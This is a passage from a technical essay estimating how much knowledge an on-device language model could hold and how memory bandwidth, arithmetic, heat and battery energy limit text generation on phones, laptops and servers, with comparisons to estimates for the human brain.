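| Allen-Zhu and Li, 8-bit, 100 exposures | 8 | 1 | 8 |
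| Allen-Zhu and Li, rounded to 4 bits after training | 16 | 0.7 | 11 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar, trained at 4 bits | 16 | 1.23 | 20 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar, ternary | 40.5 | 0.41 | 17 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | 4 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Basareh and colleagues, 16-bit | 4 | 2.1 | 8 |

Morris and colleagues' figure would double to 28 billion bits if 8-bit storage preserved random strings as well as it preserves facts, but they didn't test that. Lu and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion weights could learn about 120 million facts, less than 1% of Wikidata. All these figures come from small models. They are upper limits for real models, which also need room for grammar, reasoning and code, and which see many facts far fewer than 100 times.

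Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Wikipedia has 4.5 billion of those words, so its share is about 3 billion bits. A model in 8 GB could hold that about three to six times over. Storing Wikipedia's exact wording would take 27 billion bits at 1 bit per character and six characters per word, which is more than any row in the table.

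Estimates of how much a person has learned vary far more, from about 10⁹ to 10¹² bits. Landauer's rate gives 3 billion bits over a lifetime. A model in 8 GB could store that much on every row of the table, and so could one in the 4 GB available on a 12 GB phone, where all the capacities halve. Zheng and Meister's generous limit of 4 gigabytes, or about 32 billion bits, is 1.6 times the capacity in the best row, and the top of the range is 50 times that capacity.

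Byrnes based his 10 GB estimate on the size of a compressed GPT-3, which he assumed was 100 GB, rather than on the knowledge in it. His estimate looks four times too big for the best row. But at 2 bits for each of its 175 billion weights, GPT-3 could have held at most 44 GB of knowledge. Scaling his estimate down in proportion gives 4.4 GB, or 35 billion bits, which is a little under twice the best row.

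## Why memory bandwidth sets the speed of a model on a phone

A phone with 8 GB of free memory could hold as much knowledge as Landauer estimated a person learns in a lifetime. But to run a model, the phone also has to move the weights from memory to the processor over and over, and the speed of that transfer sets how fast the model can generate text.

### Prefill and decoding

A language model processes the prompt in a phase called prefill, then generates its answer in a phase called decoding. During prefill, all the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the processor can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to hundreds of tokens before fetching the next block. During decoding, each token depends on the one before it, so the processor can apply each block it fetches to only one token.

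The processor can't keep the weights on the chip between tokens either, because its on-chip memory is very fast but small. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, measured about 12 MB for a group of processor cores in the Xiaomi 15, a flagship phone from 2024. A model with 4 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 2 GB, more than 160 times as much. By the time the processor reaches the model's last layer, it has overwritten the first layer's weights, so it has to fetch them all again for the next token.

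A phone reads a prompt much faster than it writes a response. On a OnePlus 15, a phone from late 2025, Cai and colleagues measured a model with 7 billion weights reading its prompt at 1,411 tokens a second and writing at 16.8. At those rates, the phone would take 7 seconds to read a 10,000-token document and 10 minutes to write one that long. Both rates come from tests with only 256 tokens, and both fall as the text gets longer.

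### The tokens-per-second ceiling

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, derive the limit on decoding by comparing two times. Take a model with N weights of b bytes each, on a device that does P operations and moves B bytes per second. For each token:

time for arithmetic = 2N / P

time for fetching weights = N × b / B

The device can calculate and fetch weights at the same time, so the slower task determines the speed. Suppose a phone's graphics processor does 4 trillion operations a second and its memory delivers 70 GB/s. For 4 billion 4-bit weights, the arithmetic takes 2 milliseconds and the fetching takes 29.

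The processor also has to read the key-value cache for every token. Adding it gives the ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / (bytes of active weights + bytes of key-value cache)

The active weights are the ones the model uses for the current token. In a dense model, that means all of them.

A bandwidth of 70 GB/s is a fair round number for a good phone. Manufacturers rate the memory in most flagships at 77 to 84 GB/s, and programs get about 60 GB/s in practice. The table does not yet account for the cache.

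| Weights, at 4 bits each | Size | Most tokens per second | Time to write 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 140 | 1.2 minutes |
| 4 billion | 2 GB | 35 | 4.8 minutes |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 17.5 | 9.5 minutes |
| 20 billion | 10 GB | 7 | 24 minutes |

Seven tokens a second is about 315 words a minute, which is faster than most people read, so even the largest model in the table would be quick enough for someone reading the answer as it appears. But many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a hard problem can easily take 10,000 tokens. The user would then wait about 24 minutes for the first word of the answer. In a job with many steps, this wait would recur at every step.

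Storing weights in fewer bits raises the maximum speed proportionally, but most of the time saved can be lost if the model then generates more tokens, as Lian and colleagues' 3-bit reasoning model did.

The ceiling depends on the total size of the weights in bytes, so the number of weights doesn't matter by itself. A 12 GB phone has about 4 GB free for weights, and it can read 4 GB at most 17.5 times a second, whether that space holds 8 billion 4-bit weights or 20 billion ternary ones. If a phone gets more memory but no more bandwidth, a model that fills the memory will run more slowly. Byrnes gives 100 GB as his upper bound on human knowledge. If a phone had room for a dense model of that size, the model would need 1.4 seconds per token at the same bandwidth, and 10,000 tokens would take about four hours.

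Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of each reading of the main model. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model then checks all the guesses together, much as it would read a prompt. If the main model takes up 4 GB and the small one 0.25 GB, guessing four tokens means reading the small model four times (1 GB) and checking them means reading the main model once (4 GB), for a total of 5 GB. If the main model accepts two of the guesses and replaces the third with its own choice, the phone produces three tokens for that 5 GB, or 42 a second instead of 17.5. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *On-Device LLMs in 2026* puts the usual gain at two to three times. The gain is larger when the text is more predictable, because every wrong guess wastes some of the reading.

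### How the key-value cache overtakes the weights

The weights stay the same size as a conversation gets longer, but the cache doesn't. The earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 8B follows a general formula:

cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache stores both keys and values. A head is a part of a layer that retrieves one kind of relevant information from earlier in the text. The keys determine which earlier tokens matter, and the values determine what those tokens contribute. Every head had its own keys and values in older models, but in most newer ones several heads share a set, which makes the cache smaller and slightly reduces quality.

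Dividing the size of the weights by the cache per token gives the number of tokens at which the cache is as large as the weights. At that length, the ceiling on speed is half what it was at the start. The table assumes 4-bit weights and 16-bit numbers in the cache. The model dimensions come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* and, for Qwen2.5, from *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*.

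| Model | Weights | Cache per 1,000 tokens | Cache equals weights at |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.4 GB | 524 MB | 6,400 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0 GB | 131 MB | 30,500 tokens |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.8 GB | 57 MB | 66,000 tokens |
| Gemma 2B | 1.25 GB | 18 MB | 68,000 tokens |

The oldest model, LLaMA-2 7B, gives each of its 32 heads its own set of keys and values. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 heads share 8 sets, and in Qwen2.5 7B, 28 heads share 4. DeepSeek's models instead store a compressed summary from which they can rebuild the keys and values. Their cache is about a tenth the size it would be if each head had its own set.

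The cache would increase the time for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning on Llama 3.1 8B from 9.5 to 11.1 minutes at 70 GB/s. Starting from a long document slows the model more. With 30,000 tokens already in the cache, about 40 pages of text, it can generate at most 8.8 tokens a second from the first word. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance therefore recommends compressing the cache or dropping parts of it, and thinks this often helps more with long texts than shrinking the weights further.

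### Why servers escape

A data-centre chip has 30 to 50 times the bandwidth of a phone, and servers also do more computation with each byte they fetch. When a hundred people are using the same model, the chip can fetch a block of weights once and use it for the next token of all hundred answers. This is called batching, and it works because the conversations don't depend on each other, even though each person's tokens still come one after another.

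An H100 can read 3,350 GB/s. When it runs Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights for one user with 2,000 tokens of text so far, it reads 4.26 GB per token, so its ceiling is 786 tokens a second. With a hundred such users, it reads the weights once and a hundred separate caches, about 30 GB in all, to generate one token for each user. Each user gets up to 111 tokens a second, which is six times the phone's ceiling. The chip generates up to 11,100 tokens a second in total, 14 times as many as for one user, with the same bandwidth.

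The gain is less than a hundredfold because users can't share a cache. In this example, the caches account for 26 of the 30 GB. Once caches make up most of the data, adding users hardly raises total output, and the caches also fill the chip's memory.

Companies can also spread a model over so many chips that it fits entirely in their on-chip memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that a system from Groq, an AI chip company, writes about 300 tokens a second for each user with a model of 70 billion weights. The best single data-centre chip in the same survey could write at most 57 a second with 16-bit weights. But Groq's system uses 576 chips in about nine racks, so it makes sense only when a great many customers share it.

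A phone has one user, who is usually waiting for one answer, but it can still batch if the model works on several attempts at the same problem and then picks the best. For a model with the dimensions of Gemma 2B, one chain of 10,000 tokens takes at least 3.2 minutes at 70 GB/s, and eight chains side by side take 4.7 minutes, provided the processor keeps up with the extra arithmetic. The roughly 50% longer wait is worthwhile when a right answer is easy to recognise. Parallel attempts don't help with a problem that needs one long argument, where every step builds on the last.

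### What phones achieve

Cai and colleagues ran five models on four phones, using five programs and all three kinds of phone processor: the CPU, which runs ordinary software; the graphics processor; and the NPU, which manufacturers add for AI. On the Xiaomi 15, they also measured how fast each processor could read from working memory. The CPU and graphics processor read at 57 to 60 GB/s, and the NPU at 39.7 GB/s by its ordinary route. The next table compares the fastest speeds at which models wrote text on that phone with the ceiling at 60 GB/s.

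| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Ceiling | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 GB | 97 | 70 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.77 GB | 78 | 54 | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.61 GB | 37 | 27 | 72% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.91 GB | 31 | 23 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.81 GB | 16 | 13 | 84% |

The speeds, in tokens per second, follow the ceiling closely over a sixfold range of model sizes. The true shares are somewhat higher than the table shows, because a 4-bit model also stores scales and usually keeps a few weights at higher precision. Better software might make the models run a quarter faster on these phones, but it couldn't double their speed without a technique such as speculative decoding.

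The table leaves out results that also rounded the model's intermediate numbers, including the 16.8 tokens a second on the OnePlus 15. That rounding made the model 20% worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Without the rounding, the same phone ran at 14.3 tokens a second.

Older devices are much slower. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Large Language Models in Your Pockets*, tested seven phones and tablets, mostly with a 4-bit version of LLaMA-2 7B. The model wrote 2 to 4 tokens a second on CPU designs from around 2020, and about 10 on an iPad with Apple's M1 chip. Bandwidth doesn't explain the whole difference, because newer CPUs also have instructions designed for the model's arithmetic. Among the best devices, though, writing speeds hardly varied between manufacturers, as one would expect if similar memory bandwidth limited them all.

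A faster AI processor makes little difference to how fast a model generates text. In *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster*, Li, Qi and Chen (2026) moved four models from the CPU to the NPU of a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip, and the models generated text only 1.05 to 1.2 times as fast. The NPU did the main multiplications about 1.6 times as fast, but passing hundreds of small jobs between the two processors took up most of the time saved. By contrast, Cai and colleagues usually found the CPU faster at generating text.

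They disagree more sharply about reading the prompt. Li and colleagues found the NPU slower than the CPU, while Cai and colleagues found it several times faster with the best software. The difference is probably due to llama.cpp, the program Li and colleagues used. Cai and colleagues inspected its code and found that it used the NPU's vector unit but not its matrix unit, which can do 24 times as much arithmetic. Leaving the matrix unit idle matters a great deal in prefill, but in decoding, where memory mostly limits speed, llama.cpp was about as fast as Qualcomm's own software.

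### When software misses the ceiling

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* tested four Nvidia graphics processors and showed that bandwidth can be a misleading guide to speed. The fast H100 reached 27% of its ceiling and the slower L4 reached 81%, apparently because the CPU takes time to send the graphics processor each small piece of work. To test this explanation, the study recorded the whole sequence of instructions for a token once and had the graphics processor replay it, so the CPU didn't have to send the pieces one at a time. This made the H100 1.26 times as fast, but the L4 only 1.03 times as fast.

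That supports the explanation but doesn't account for the whole gap, because the H100 still used well under half its bandwidth. The L4 is the better guide to phones. Phones get close to the maximum speed their bandwidth allows partly because their memory is slow, which gives the CPU plenty of time to send the next instruction while the last batch of weights is still arriving.

The speed gained from smaller weights also depends on the program running the model. On the L4, Qwen2.5 7B took 62 milliseconds per token with 16-bit weights. Cutting the weights to 4 bits should make it nearly four times as fast, and a program whose code suited the L4's design achieved this, taking 17 milliseconds. One widely used program took 59 milliseconds, and another took 45. All three stored the weights in about the same space, but the slower two lost time unpacking and multiplying them. With the fastest program,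 the L4 came within 50% of the H100's best 16-bit time, although the H100 has 11 times the bandwidth.

Long texts also slow the model more than the formula predicts. Mistral 7B on the L4 reached 74% of the ceiling with 2,048 tokens of text but 35% with 16,384 tokens, even though the formula already includes the larger cache.

### Competing with other apps

On a phone, the CPU, graphics processor and NPU share the same memory, so a model that uses most of the bandwidth leaves little for anything else. Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference in the Shadows*, ran Llama 3.1 8B in the background on a OnePlus 13 while they swiped through 25 popular apps, one at a time. The share of frames that stuttered rose by 153%. In the chat app Discord, it was nearly 18 times as high as without the model. The model generated text only 1.64% more slowly.

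The cause was slower access to working memory. The CPU spent 3.8 times as long waiting for it, while the other likely causes were ruled out. The CPU and graphics processor weren't overloaded, the chip wasn't slowing down to cool off, and the apps' data stayed in on-chip memory as often as before. The phone's design gives the NPU priority over other processors for memory access because its usual jobs include processing video during recording, when late frames are lost. A language model that runs on the NPU gets the same priority, even if it is only summarising notifications.

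Xin and colleagues fixed much of this in software. Their system, Sereno, uses speculative decoding and pauses the small guessing model whenever memory gets busy. Compared with ordinary NPU decoding, it cut stutters by 58.5% on average, and the guessing still made the model write 26% faster. This works well for short background tasks. An assistant that reasoned all day would constantly have to share the bandwidth, so its dependable speed would be lower than the phone's rating suggests.

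### The brain's equivalent bandwidth

Estimates of the brain's bandwidth start from the number of times per second that a pulse reaches a synapse. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses receives 0.1 to 1 pulse a second, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ arrivals a second. A computer that had to fetch one byte for each arrival would need to read 10 to 100 TB/s, roughly 140 to 1,400 times a phone's memory bandwidth and 3 to 30 times an H100's. The brain avoids this problem because each synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place.

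Cannell uses the upper figure. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, reads about 1 TB/s, so a brain-sized model would need about 100 of them to read memory fast enough. He considers memory bandwidth a much more serious obstacle than arithmetic, since one card can do about 10¹⁴ operations a second.

But 100 of these cards have only 2.4 TB of memory. Storing a brain-sized model at one byte per synapse would take about 4,200 cards, which together would have 42 times the bandwidth that Cannell asks for. Phones also fall further short of the brain in memory than in bandwidth, by a factor of 8,000 compared with at most 1,400. For a model with as many weights as the brain has synapses, memory capacity is therefore a tighter limit than bandwidth.

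Byrnes replies that an AI would need to read far less than that. If a person's knowledge fits in 10 GB, one RTX 4090 can read all of it 100 times a second, or 30 times in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought. He admits he has no tight argument that this is enough for thinking at human speed. He also doubts that a mind has to consult everything it knows for each thought, since people often fail to remember something until they get a hint.

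A phone could read the same 10 GB seven times a second, or about twice per thought. If each reading produces one token, the phone could write about twice as fast as people talk. Whether it could also think at human speed depends on how many tokens a model needs for a problem that a person would solve silently, and nobody has a good way to count the steps in silent thought. If a model needed 10,000 tokens for a problem that a person solves in five minutes, the phone would take about 24 minutes.

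Learning could need even more bandwidth. If an AI has to keep track of all the false hypotheses that Byrnes described in his 2024 corrections, it may have to read and update far more than the knowledge it ends up with. Byrnes wrote that this possibility gave him a concrete reason to worry about bandwidth instead of a vague one, though he expects researchers to find ways around the problem.

### Faster memory for phones

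LPDDR6, the next standard for phone memory, has just arrived. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 supports it, and Simons (2026), in *The Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 is a giant upgrade*, reported the chip's launch on 22 September. Phone chips usually have four channels to memory. Each channel carries 16 bits at a time with the current standard, LPDDR5X, and 24 with LPDDR6, though some of the extra bits are used for error checking and similar tasks. At the same speed per wire, LPDDR6 delivers about a third more data.

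Chips from Apple and Xiaomi now offer about 115 GB/s, according to Gangwar (2026), in *The next Snapdragon flagship chip may take a weird step backward*. That raises the maximum speed of a 4 GB model to 29 tokens a second. A phone with four channels of the fastest LPDDR6 in the standard would reach about 154 GB/s, which would raise the maximum to 38 tokens a second.

Progress may be uneven, though. Gangwar also reports a rumour that Qualcomm's next flagship chip will support only LPDDR5X, which would limit it to about 84 GB/s. Hüber, in *Smartphone-SoC*, says the supposed reason is the memory shortage. The rumour comes from one anonymous source who had information about early samples, and Qualcomm hasn't commented. The rumour is plausible because phone makers have already been putting less memory in phones to save money.

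A bigger increase in bandwidth could come from stacking memory chips and connecting them to the processor with many more wires, as data-centre chips do. Samsung said in early 2025 that it aimed to have stacked memory for phones, with more than 200 GB/s of bandwidth, ready in 2028. At 200 GB/s, a 4 GB model could generate 50 tokens a second and finish a 10,000-token chain of reasoning in a little over three minutes. Samsung set that date before the shortage began, and stacked memory will cost more per gigabyte than ordinary memory.

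The memory bandwidth of phones has grown about as slowly as their memory capacity. It rose from about 34 GB/s on the iPhone XS in 2018 to 115 GB/s in 2026, which is a doubling every 4.6 years. If that continues, a phone will match the RTX 4090's 1 TB/s in about 2041 and reach the low estimate for the brain, 10 TB/s, in about 2056.

Phone memory has grown in capacity almost as much as in bandwidth, so reading all of it takes nearly as long as it used to. The iPhone XS could read its entire 4 GB about 8.5 times a second, and a 12 GB phone with 115 GB/s of bandwidth can read all of its memory 9.6 times a second. A dense model that filled the same share of memory on each phone would therefore generate text at nearly the same speed on both.

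## Whether arithmetic, power or memory runs out first

Premise 4 is that a device runs out of memory before it runs out of arithmetic or energy. We can test this on a recent flagship phone, using measurements by Cai and colleagues, and on a laptop with a Snapdragon X2 Elite chip, using Qualcomm's own figures from *Snapdragon X2 Elite*.

### How much arithmetic sits idle

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. A model that is writing text does two operations with each weight, so:

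operations per byte = 2 / bytes per weight

That gives 1 operation per byte for 16-bit weights and 4 for 4-bit weights. The matching figure for a chip is its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. If a chip can do 100 operations per byte and the program does only 4, the chip's arithmetic units are busy 4% of the time.

| Processor | Trillion operations per second | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations possible per byte | Busy while writing, 4-bit weights |
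|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone CPU | 0.5 | 60 | 8 | 48% |
| Phone graphics processor | 4 | 60 | 67 | 6% |
| Phone NPU | 15 | 40 | 375 | 1% |
| Laptop NPU (X2 Elite) | 80 | 152 | 526 | 0.8% |

The processors use different numerical precisions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Manufacturers' ratings are also unreliable, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* warns. Published papers list both 45 and 73 trillion operations a second for the NPU in one phone chip, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured 12 trillion on the same generation of NPU at 16-bit precision. But even if the laptop's NPU reached only a fifth of its rating, 96% of its arithmetic capacity would still sit idle. Laptop graphics processors have less arithmetic capacity relative to their memory bandwidth. Bi and colleagues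 measured about 36 operations per byte on Apple's M1 Pro, which would leave 89% of its arithmetic capacity idle with 4-bit weights.

The NPU's design explains much of the waste. Its matrix unit multiplies 32-by-32 blocks of numbers, and each row of the input block can hold a different token. A model generating one answer processes one token at a time, so 31 of the 32 rows are empty.

*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, the Hailo-10H, a small AI chip attached to a Raspberry Pi. The chip's maker rates it at 40 trillion operations a second, but it generated only 6.9 tokens a second with a model of 1.5 billion weights. That takes about 21 billion operations a second, or one two-thousandth of the rating. Tummalapalli and colleagues attribute the gap to the chip's slow memory.

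Newer chips can widen the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Between the first and second generations of its Snapdragon X Elite laptop chips, Qualcomm raised the NPU's rating from 45 to 80 trillion operations a second, but it raised the standard version's memory bandwidth only from 135 to 152 GB/s. Apple has kept its phone NPU at about 35 trillion operations a second since 2023 and emphasised bandwidth instead, which suits text generation better.

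### When arithmetic is the limit

When a model reads a prompt, the intensity rises in proportion to the number of tokens it processes at once. With 4-bit weights, the phone's graphics processor reaches its arithmetic limit at about 17 tokens at a time and the NPU at about 94. Most prompts are longer than that. Reading 10,000 tokens with a model of 4 billion weights takes at least 8 × 10¹³ operations. At full speed, the NPU would need 5 seconds for these, the graphics processor 20 seconds and the CPU nearly 3 minutes.

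Images and video also need a lot of arithmetic, because a model turns each picture into many tokens and processes them together. *Phase Matters* (2026) reports that on a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone chip, interpreting the picture and reading the prompt are heavy on arithmetic, while writing the answer is still limited by bandwidth. If each video frame becomes 250 tokens, a model with 4 billion weights would need 2 trillion operations a second to process one frame a second, and 20 trillion to process ten, which is more than the phone's NPU can do. Reading the weights ten times a second would use only 20 GB/s. An assistant that processed live video from the phone's camera would therefore run out of arithmetic first.

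The empty rows in the NPU's matrix unit can also hold tokens from different answers to the same question. Hao and colleagues used them to generate many answers in parallel and pick the best, and small models matched or beat larger models that answered once. The spare capacity was hard to use, though. Qualcomm's own software gives many weights a single shared scale, and a Llama model with 1 billion weights rounded this way solved 2% of the problems in a maths test. It solved 16% when small groups of weights had separate scales, but the NPU's vector unit has to unpack those groups, and a single thread there does less than a three-hundredth of the matrix unit's arithmetic. Hao and colleagues had to rearrange the weights and replace some calculations with lookup tables to make the method fast enough.

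### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, in which a large model checks a small one's guesses, also trades idle arithmetic for bandwidth, and unlike parallel sampling it speeds up a single answer. Suppose the large model accepts each guess with probability a and discards everything after the first wrong one. It always adds one token of its own, so with k guesses the average number of tokens per reading of its weights is:

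1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

If a is 0.7 and k is 4, this comes to 2.8 tokens. The large model processes five positions instead of one, which raises the intensity from 4 to 20 operations per byte. A phone's graphics processor or NPU can easily handle that, but the CPU can manage only 8. On the CPU, each check would take 2.4 times as long as writing one token, so the gain would shrink from 2.8 times to less than 1.2, before counting the time spent drafting.

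Measurements on phones fit this well. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution*, tested models of 0.5 to 3 billion weights on three phones. On the CPU, models ran at 0.92 to 1.13 times their original speed when they drafted text by copying likely phrases from the prompt, and at 0.56 to 1.18 times when a separate small model wrote the drafts. On the NPU, speculative decoding alone cut the time per token from 57 to 35 milliseconds for a 1.5-billion-weight model and from 72 to 48 milliseconds for a 3-billion-weight model.

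The full system drafts text by copying from the prompt, reuses some rejected guesses, and hides the delay when the NPU switches from reading to writing. It ran 1.06 to 3.81 times as fast as the same software without speculation. The gains were largest for summaries, which repeat much of the source text. Original reasoning repeats less of the prompt, so it would probably gain less.

Reading from memory less often also saves energy. Chen and colleagues' system used between 10% and 76% less energy than ordinary decoding. But with the smallest main model, a separate drafting model used more energy than it saved.

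The NPU's spare arithmetic also runs out. Chen and colleagues found that checking up to about 32 tokens took nearly the same time as checking one. In *Lever*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that with an 8-billion-weight model, checking 32 tokens took 1.26 seconds and checking 16 took 0.83. About a fifth of that time went on computation the phone then discarded. The two results are probably compatible, because Wang, Li and colleagues used larger models on a phone with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, and Chen and colleagues also saw smaller gains on their phone with that chip.

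### The energy cost of a token

*Any-Rate* (2026) uses a figure of about 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for moving one bit from a device's working memory to its processor. The paper estimates that a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B uses 0.144 joules per token, almost none of it for arithmetic. The estimate assumes an efficient research chip that does 88 trillion operations per joule. Arithmetic on a phone's processor will use more energy.

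At a round 4 picojoules per bit, the energy for reading memory is:

joules per token = bytes read × 8 × 4 × 10⁻¹²

A 2 GB model needs 0.064 joules per token. At 35 tokens per second, the maximum for a bandwidth of 70 GB/s, it draws 2.2 watts. A 4 GB model needs twice the energy per token but generates half as many tokens per second, so it also draws 2.2 watts. When memory runs at full bandwidth, its power draw depends only on that bandwidth and the energy per bit.

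A phone has no fan and can shed only a few watts of heat. *EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 42 °C as the limit for a comfortable back cover. A phone has about 250 square centimetres of surface, and air and radiation carry away roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree above room temperature. In a 25 °C room, a phone at 42 °C all over would therefore shed about 4 watts. The screen, processor, radio and memory together have to stay within that limit.

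| Memory | Bandwidth | Power at 4 picojoules per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Good phone | 70 GB/s | 2.2 W |
| Fastest phones of 2026 | 115 GB/s | 3.7 W |
| Fastest LPDDR6 | 154 GB/s | 4.9 W |
| Stacked memory planned for phones | 200 GB/s | 6.4 W |
| RTX 4090's bandwidth | 1,000 GB/s | 32 W |

The memory limit is partly an energy limit. At 4 picojoules per bit, 4 watts can move 125 GB/s of data, and only if nothing else in the phone uses power. Faster memory would still help with short answers, because a cool phone takes time to heat up. For continuous work, memory makers also have to reduce the energy per bit. Stacked memory could do this because its connections are shorter. If it halved the energy per bit, 200 GB/s would take 3.2 watts.

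The laptop has more room. Its 152 GB/s would cost 4.9 watts, which a laptop with a fan can easily handle.

### Throttling and battery drain

A chip that gets too hot throttles, or runs more slowly, to prevent damage. Tummalapalli and colleagues had an iPhone 16 Pro write the same 819-token essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs, using a 4-bit Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. Its speed fell from 40.5 tokens a second at the start to 23.7 by the end, and most of the drop came within four runs, or about two minutes. A Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed only from 12.2 to 10.4 tokens a second, but the researchers had turned its screen off and chosen settings to keep it cool.

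The iPhone's battery fell by 5% in about 11 minutes. If the battery holds a typical 54,000 joules, the phone used about 4 watts, or 0.16 joules per token. The battery reading is crude, but the result agrees with the estimate of how much heat a phone can shed. The S24 Ultra used a similar 0.146 joules per token. Reading the language model's weights should take only 0.025 joules per token, about a sixth of either figure. The rest goes to the processor and other components that stay on, so the wattages in the table are minimums for a phone running a model.

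At the iPhone's rate, a full charge would produce about 330,000 tokens. If energy use rises in proportion to model size, a 4 GB model would produce about 63,000, enough for six 10,000-token chains of reasoning. That is plenty for someone who asks a few hard questions a day, but a phone would need a charger to work through problems all day.

The laptop that Tummalapalli and colleagues tested, which had an Nvidia RTX 4050 graphics chip, generated 132 tokens a second without throttling but drew 34 watts. They estimate that its battery would last two to three hours. On battery, the graphics chip was limited to less than half of its full power.

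Heat can slow reading more than writing. *ThermE* (2026) ran an 8-billion-weight model for hours at 48 °C on a small chip that was not inside a phone. After long throttling, the wait for the first token was 2.43 times as long, but each later token took only 1.11 times as long. This makes sense if throttling mainly slows arithmetic, since writing leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. On the iPhone, however, reading and writing speeds both fell by 40 to 50%.

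Learning on the device slows down too. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on an iPhone. Training started at 166 tokens a second but settled at 83 to 89, even with the phone plugged in. At that speed, a phone training around the clock would process about 7 million tokens a day. That is enough for all of one person's messages and documents from a typical day, but an AI that learned by trial and error could quickly need more.

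Running a chip more slowly can save energy, because higher clock speeds need higher voltages and power rises with the square of the voltage. Zou and colleagues found that slowing a phone's text generation by 20% produced 40% more tokens per joule. In another test, lower clock speeds cut the power used by the NPU and memory by 44%, and the phone still generated more than 10 tokens a second. That is faster than people read, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning could take up to 17 minutes.

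These savings cover only the NPU and memory. When the model runs slowly, the rest of the phone draws power for longer, and *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) warns that throttling can therefore increase the total energy a task uses. Zou and colleagues' system, which chooses the clock speeds automatically, reduced the whole device's energy use by at most 11%.

Better software could save more energy. Li and colleagues found that moving a model entirely from the CPU to the NPU increased battery drain by 22 to 51%, partly because of the handoffs that also limited its speed. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the CPU could account for 30% of the energy even when the NPU did nearly all the calculation, because the CPU kept checking whether the NPU had finished. They estimate that better settings could cut energy use with the NPU by up to 53%.

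### A brain-sized model on a phone battery

If a phone could hold the 59 terabytes that 10¹⁴ synapses might store, reading all of it once at 4 picojoules per bit would take about 1,900 joules. A full battery would hold enough energy for 28 readings. If each reading produced one token, the phone would write about 20 words per charge.

Faster memory wouldn't be enough to let a phone run an AI with as many weights as the human brain has synapses, because writing 10 tokens a second would take 19 kilowatts, about a thousand times the power the brain uses. An AI of that size could run on a phone only if it read a tiny fraction of its weights for each token.

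If the smaller estimates of human knowledge are right, reading it from memory takes much less energy. At Byrnes's estimate of 10 GB, each reading takes 0.32 joules, so one charge would allow about 170,000 readings. At his upper bound of 100 GB, it would allow 17,000, enough for fewer than two long chains of reasoning. These figures count only the energy used by the memory, so a real phone would manage fewer readings.

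### How much arithmetic a brain does

Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s comes mainly from counting signals. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 pulse a second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOPs to model each pulse's effect. He also checks the range by other methods, including scaling up from artificial systems that do the work of the visual cortex and estimating the most computation physics allows with the energy the brain uses. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a brain and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

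Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a generous estimate. He prefers the lower synapse count and allows one FLOP per pulse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He would then divide by perhaps another 100, because a program can use the brain's methods without simulating its neurons, but he admits that he doesn't justify that number. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in early 2023 was far higher. It predicted that an AI that matches people would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first such AI appears.

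| Processor | Operations per second | Times short of 10¹⁴ | Times short of 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone graphics processor | 4 × 10¹² | 25 | 250 |
| Phone NPU | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 7 | 67 |
| Laptop NPU (X2 Elite) | 8 × 10¹³ | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 1.2 | 12 |

The NPU figures count 8-bit operations, which are simpler than FLOPs, so they flatter the NPUs.

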